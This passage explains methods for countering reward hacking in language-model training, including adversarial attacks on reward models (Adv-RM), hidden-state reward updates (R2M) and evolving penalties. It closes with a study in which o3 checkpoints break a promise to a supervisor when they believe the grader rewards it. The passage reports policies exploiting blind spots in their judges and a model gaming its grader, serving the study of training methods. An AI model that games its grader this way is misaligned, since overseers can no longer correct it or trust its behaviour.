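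Restarting the policy also erases any good behavior it had learned. Wolf's team suspects that blending could catch up after more rounds, and blending did benefit from a larger reward model.

The average scores did not show all of the remaining problem. When the team compared the full range of scores from the two reward models, the mismatch grew again in every round as the policy moved far from its starting point. Retraining makes a judge more accurate about the outputs it trained on, but the policy then starts producing different outputs.

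### Searching for the judge's mistakes

Instead of waiting for the policy to find an exploit, a designer can train a second policy to look for one. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, call their method Adv-RM. It uses two reward models, the one under attack, $R_1$, and another for comparison, $R_2$. The attacking policy earns

$$R_{\text{attack}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x)\\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

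where $T(x)$ is the average score of the original model's responses to prompt $x$, and $C$ is large enough that the second case always pays less. The attacker therefore looks for responses that $R_1$ scores above average and $R_2$ scores very low.

Bukharin and colleagues keep the attacks on which the two models disagree unusually strongly. They pair each one with an ordinary response that scored above average and label the ordinary response as better, so nobody has to read either. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch, and repeat the attack. After two rounds, the attacker could no longer find any successful attacks.

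In a simulated setting where a gold model checked the attacks, they succeeded on all 128 test prompts, each time producing a response that the target scored above average and the gold model scored at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. An ordinary policy trained for three times too long produced such responses on only 1.3% of prompts. The attack also succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, one with 340 billion parameters. These models gave high scores to text with no punctuation and to responses with random words in the middle.

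Such responses are cruder than most of the exploits described so far, but training reward models on them let policies train for three times as many steps before showing reward hacking.

In these experiments, disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with quality, as measured by the gold score, among ordinary responses (−0.05), but a strong negative correlation among the attacker's responses (−0.70). Extreme disagreement is thus a good sign of trouble, but penalizing disagreement in an ensemble would mostly add noise while the policy is still writing ordinary responses.

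The attack can't find a shared blind spot, as these invented scores for the film agent show, with $\lambda = 1.5$ and all three outputs above the threshold:

| Output | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good review | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Praise words, overrated by $R_1$ | 2.0 | −1.0 | 3.5 |
| Template, overrated by both | 3.0 | 3.0 | −1.5 |

The attacker earns less reward for the template than for the good review, so its search moves away from the template. When the attacks stop succeeding, the attacker can no longer find bad responses on which the two models disagree, but the template may still score 3.0.

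### Using the policy's internal states

Retraining a whole reward model at every step takes too much computation. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update only a small part of it. Their method, R2M, also feeds the reward model the policy's hidden states, the lists of numbers the policy computes internally as it processes a response. The team had found that two responses tend to have more similar hidden states if people gave them the same verdict.

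A small network called a cross-attention module picks out the useful parts of the hidden states and combines them with the reward model's own representation of the response. This information starts with no weight and gains influence during training. After each policy update, the system takes the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, labels the higher-scoring one as better, and adjusts the module and the final scoring layer. An extra term in the training objective favors clearer separation between the scores within a group.

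With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, a training algorithm similar to GRPO gave these win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares responses:

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 22.6% |
| Frozen | 30.2% |
| Trained further on preference data beforehand | 32.2% |
| Only the scoring layer updated | 31.8% |
| R2M with random noise in place of hidden states | 26.4% |
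| R2M without updates | 27.4% |
| R2M | 38.2% |

The responses were also slightly shorter than with the frozen reward model, so padding doesn't explain the gain. On summaries, the win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%.

But all the new labels come from the reward model itself. If it gives the film agent's template the highest score in a group, the update trains it to prefer the template even more. Huang and colleagues reasonably argue that random errors in the scores cancel out on average, but errors from a blind spot are systematic and don't. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues note that reward signals generated entirely by the model often fail, and that outside preference data is still necessary.

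After training with the Llama policy, R2M's reward model agreed with 78.6% of the preferences in a test set, compared with 72.3% for the frozen model. Updates that only reinforced old mistakes would be unlikely to produce this gain, so the hidden states probably do carry useful information. However, the test set contained ordinary responses, so the result doesn't show whether the model is accurate where it matters most, on the unusual responses that a policy finds late in training. R2M adapts the judge to the policy with very little compute, but it has no source of information that would reveal the judge's errors.

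### Adding penalties during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, leave the reward model frozen and add new components to the reward. Every five steps, a large language model examines 32 recent responses along with their scores, looks for undesirable habits among the ones that training is reinforcing, and writes a description of at most one new habit to penalise. A smaller model then checks every response for every habit on the list. The reward is

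$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda \sum_{j} h_j(x,y),$$

where $h_j$ is 1 if the response shows habit $j$ and 0 otherwise. The team set $\lambda$ to 0.5.

They trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on two tasks, replying to patients as a counsellor and writing short stories. They used separate benchmarks to check quality:

| Task | Reward | Best score | Average late in training |
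|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Stories | Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Stories | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Without penalties, about 60% of the counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The habits also spread to the model's written reasoning, which the reward model never scored.

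Baldo and colleagues then retrained the reward model on the habits they had discovered. This didn't prevent reward hacking, and adding penalties still gave better results than using the retrained model alone.

One reason may be that many of these habits aren't errors in any single response. A labeller who saw one reply that began with "Okay" would have no reason to mark it down. The opening becomes a fault when most replies use it, but a reward model can't detect that because it scores each response separately. The music accompanist's two chords and ChatGPT's goblins were similar faults. A discriminator can catch this kind of repetition, and so can a model that examines 32 responses together.

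A fixed penalty can be too small to remove a habit. If the reward model scores a habit 0.8 too high, a penalty of 0.5 still leaves a net gain of 0.3. The most common counselling habits did persist at low rates until the end of training. The model that checks for habits is also a learned judge, so the policy may learn forms of a habit that the checker misses.

### Costs and limits

For simple tasks, labels can be cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that about 5,000 comparisons of game clips took five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. But a clip lasts only a second or two, and anyone can tell which one looks better. The reward model in the counselling experiment depended on clinical psychologists, whose time costs much more, and it would be impractical to ask them for new labels every few steps. Several of the newer methods therefore use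 a model to do the labelling, but the labels may contain that model's mistakes.

A changing reward also makes training less stable. In the film example with equal weights and no KL penalty, lowering the template's score by 0.15 is enough to switch the best policy from writing only templates to writing only good reviews. Wolf and colleagues describe the ideal end point as a reward model $\phi^*$ that retraining would leave unchanged:

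$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}(\phi^*)}\big[\text{loss}(x,y;\phi)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}(\phi^*)$ is the distribution of outputs from a policy trained against $\phi^*$. There is a proof that repeated retraining converges to such a model, but it requires small changes in the judge to cause only small changes in the policy's outputs. Wolf's team points out that reinforcement learning doesn't generally meet this condition.

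Designers can limit the disruption. Singh's robot stored its past experience without the rewards and scored it again with the latest classifier, so it never learned from outdated scores. The music accompanist's two-phase schedule kept its discriminator frozen most of the time. When the reward is a sum, the designer also has to rescale a judge's scores after retraining it. If retraining doubled the spread of the classifier's scores, a weight of 3 would act like a weight of 6, and the film agent's praise string won at any weight above 5.

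A judge that trains only on recent outputs may forget old exploits. Once the film agent stops writing the template, the discriminator's new training data no longer includes it. The template's score can then drift back up until writing it raises the agent's reward again. The simplest protection is keeping the old examples, as Singh's and Bukharin's teams did. Forgetting seems to have been mild over four rounds, because Wolf's team found that an equal-sized mixture of old and new comparisons did only slightly better than the new ones alone, but it could matter more in a longer run.

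Retraining a judge won't remove a blind spot that its human labellers share, such as a liking for flattery. The designer then has to give the labellers better information, like the white lines in the grasping task, or add a check that doesn't depend on their impressions. Wang and colleagues warn more generally that a policy and a judge that adapt to each other may settle on a form of reward hacking that is harder to see.

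Retraining may also fail if the policy has learned to work out what its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency, which they call reward-seeking, in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The second copy's documents described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who prefer finishing the task. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. With a version from late in training, the first copy broke the promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. With an earlier version,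 the figures were 40% and 24%, so the model had become much more sensitive to what it believed the grader rewarded. Adding training examples in which a bad habit earns a low reward, the usual remedy, does not help if a reward-seeking policy correctly predicts the new judge. The policy will behave well on those examples and score as highly as one that has the intended goal, so training cannot favour one over the other.
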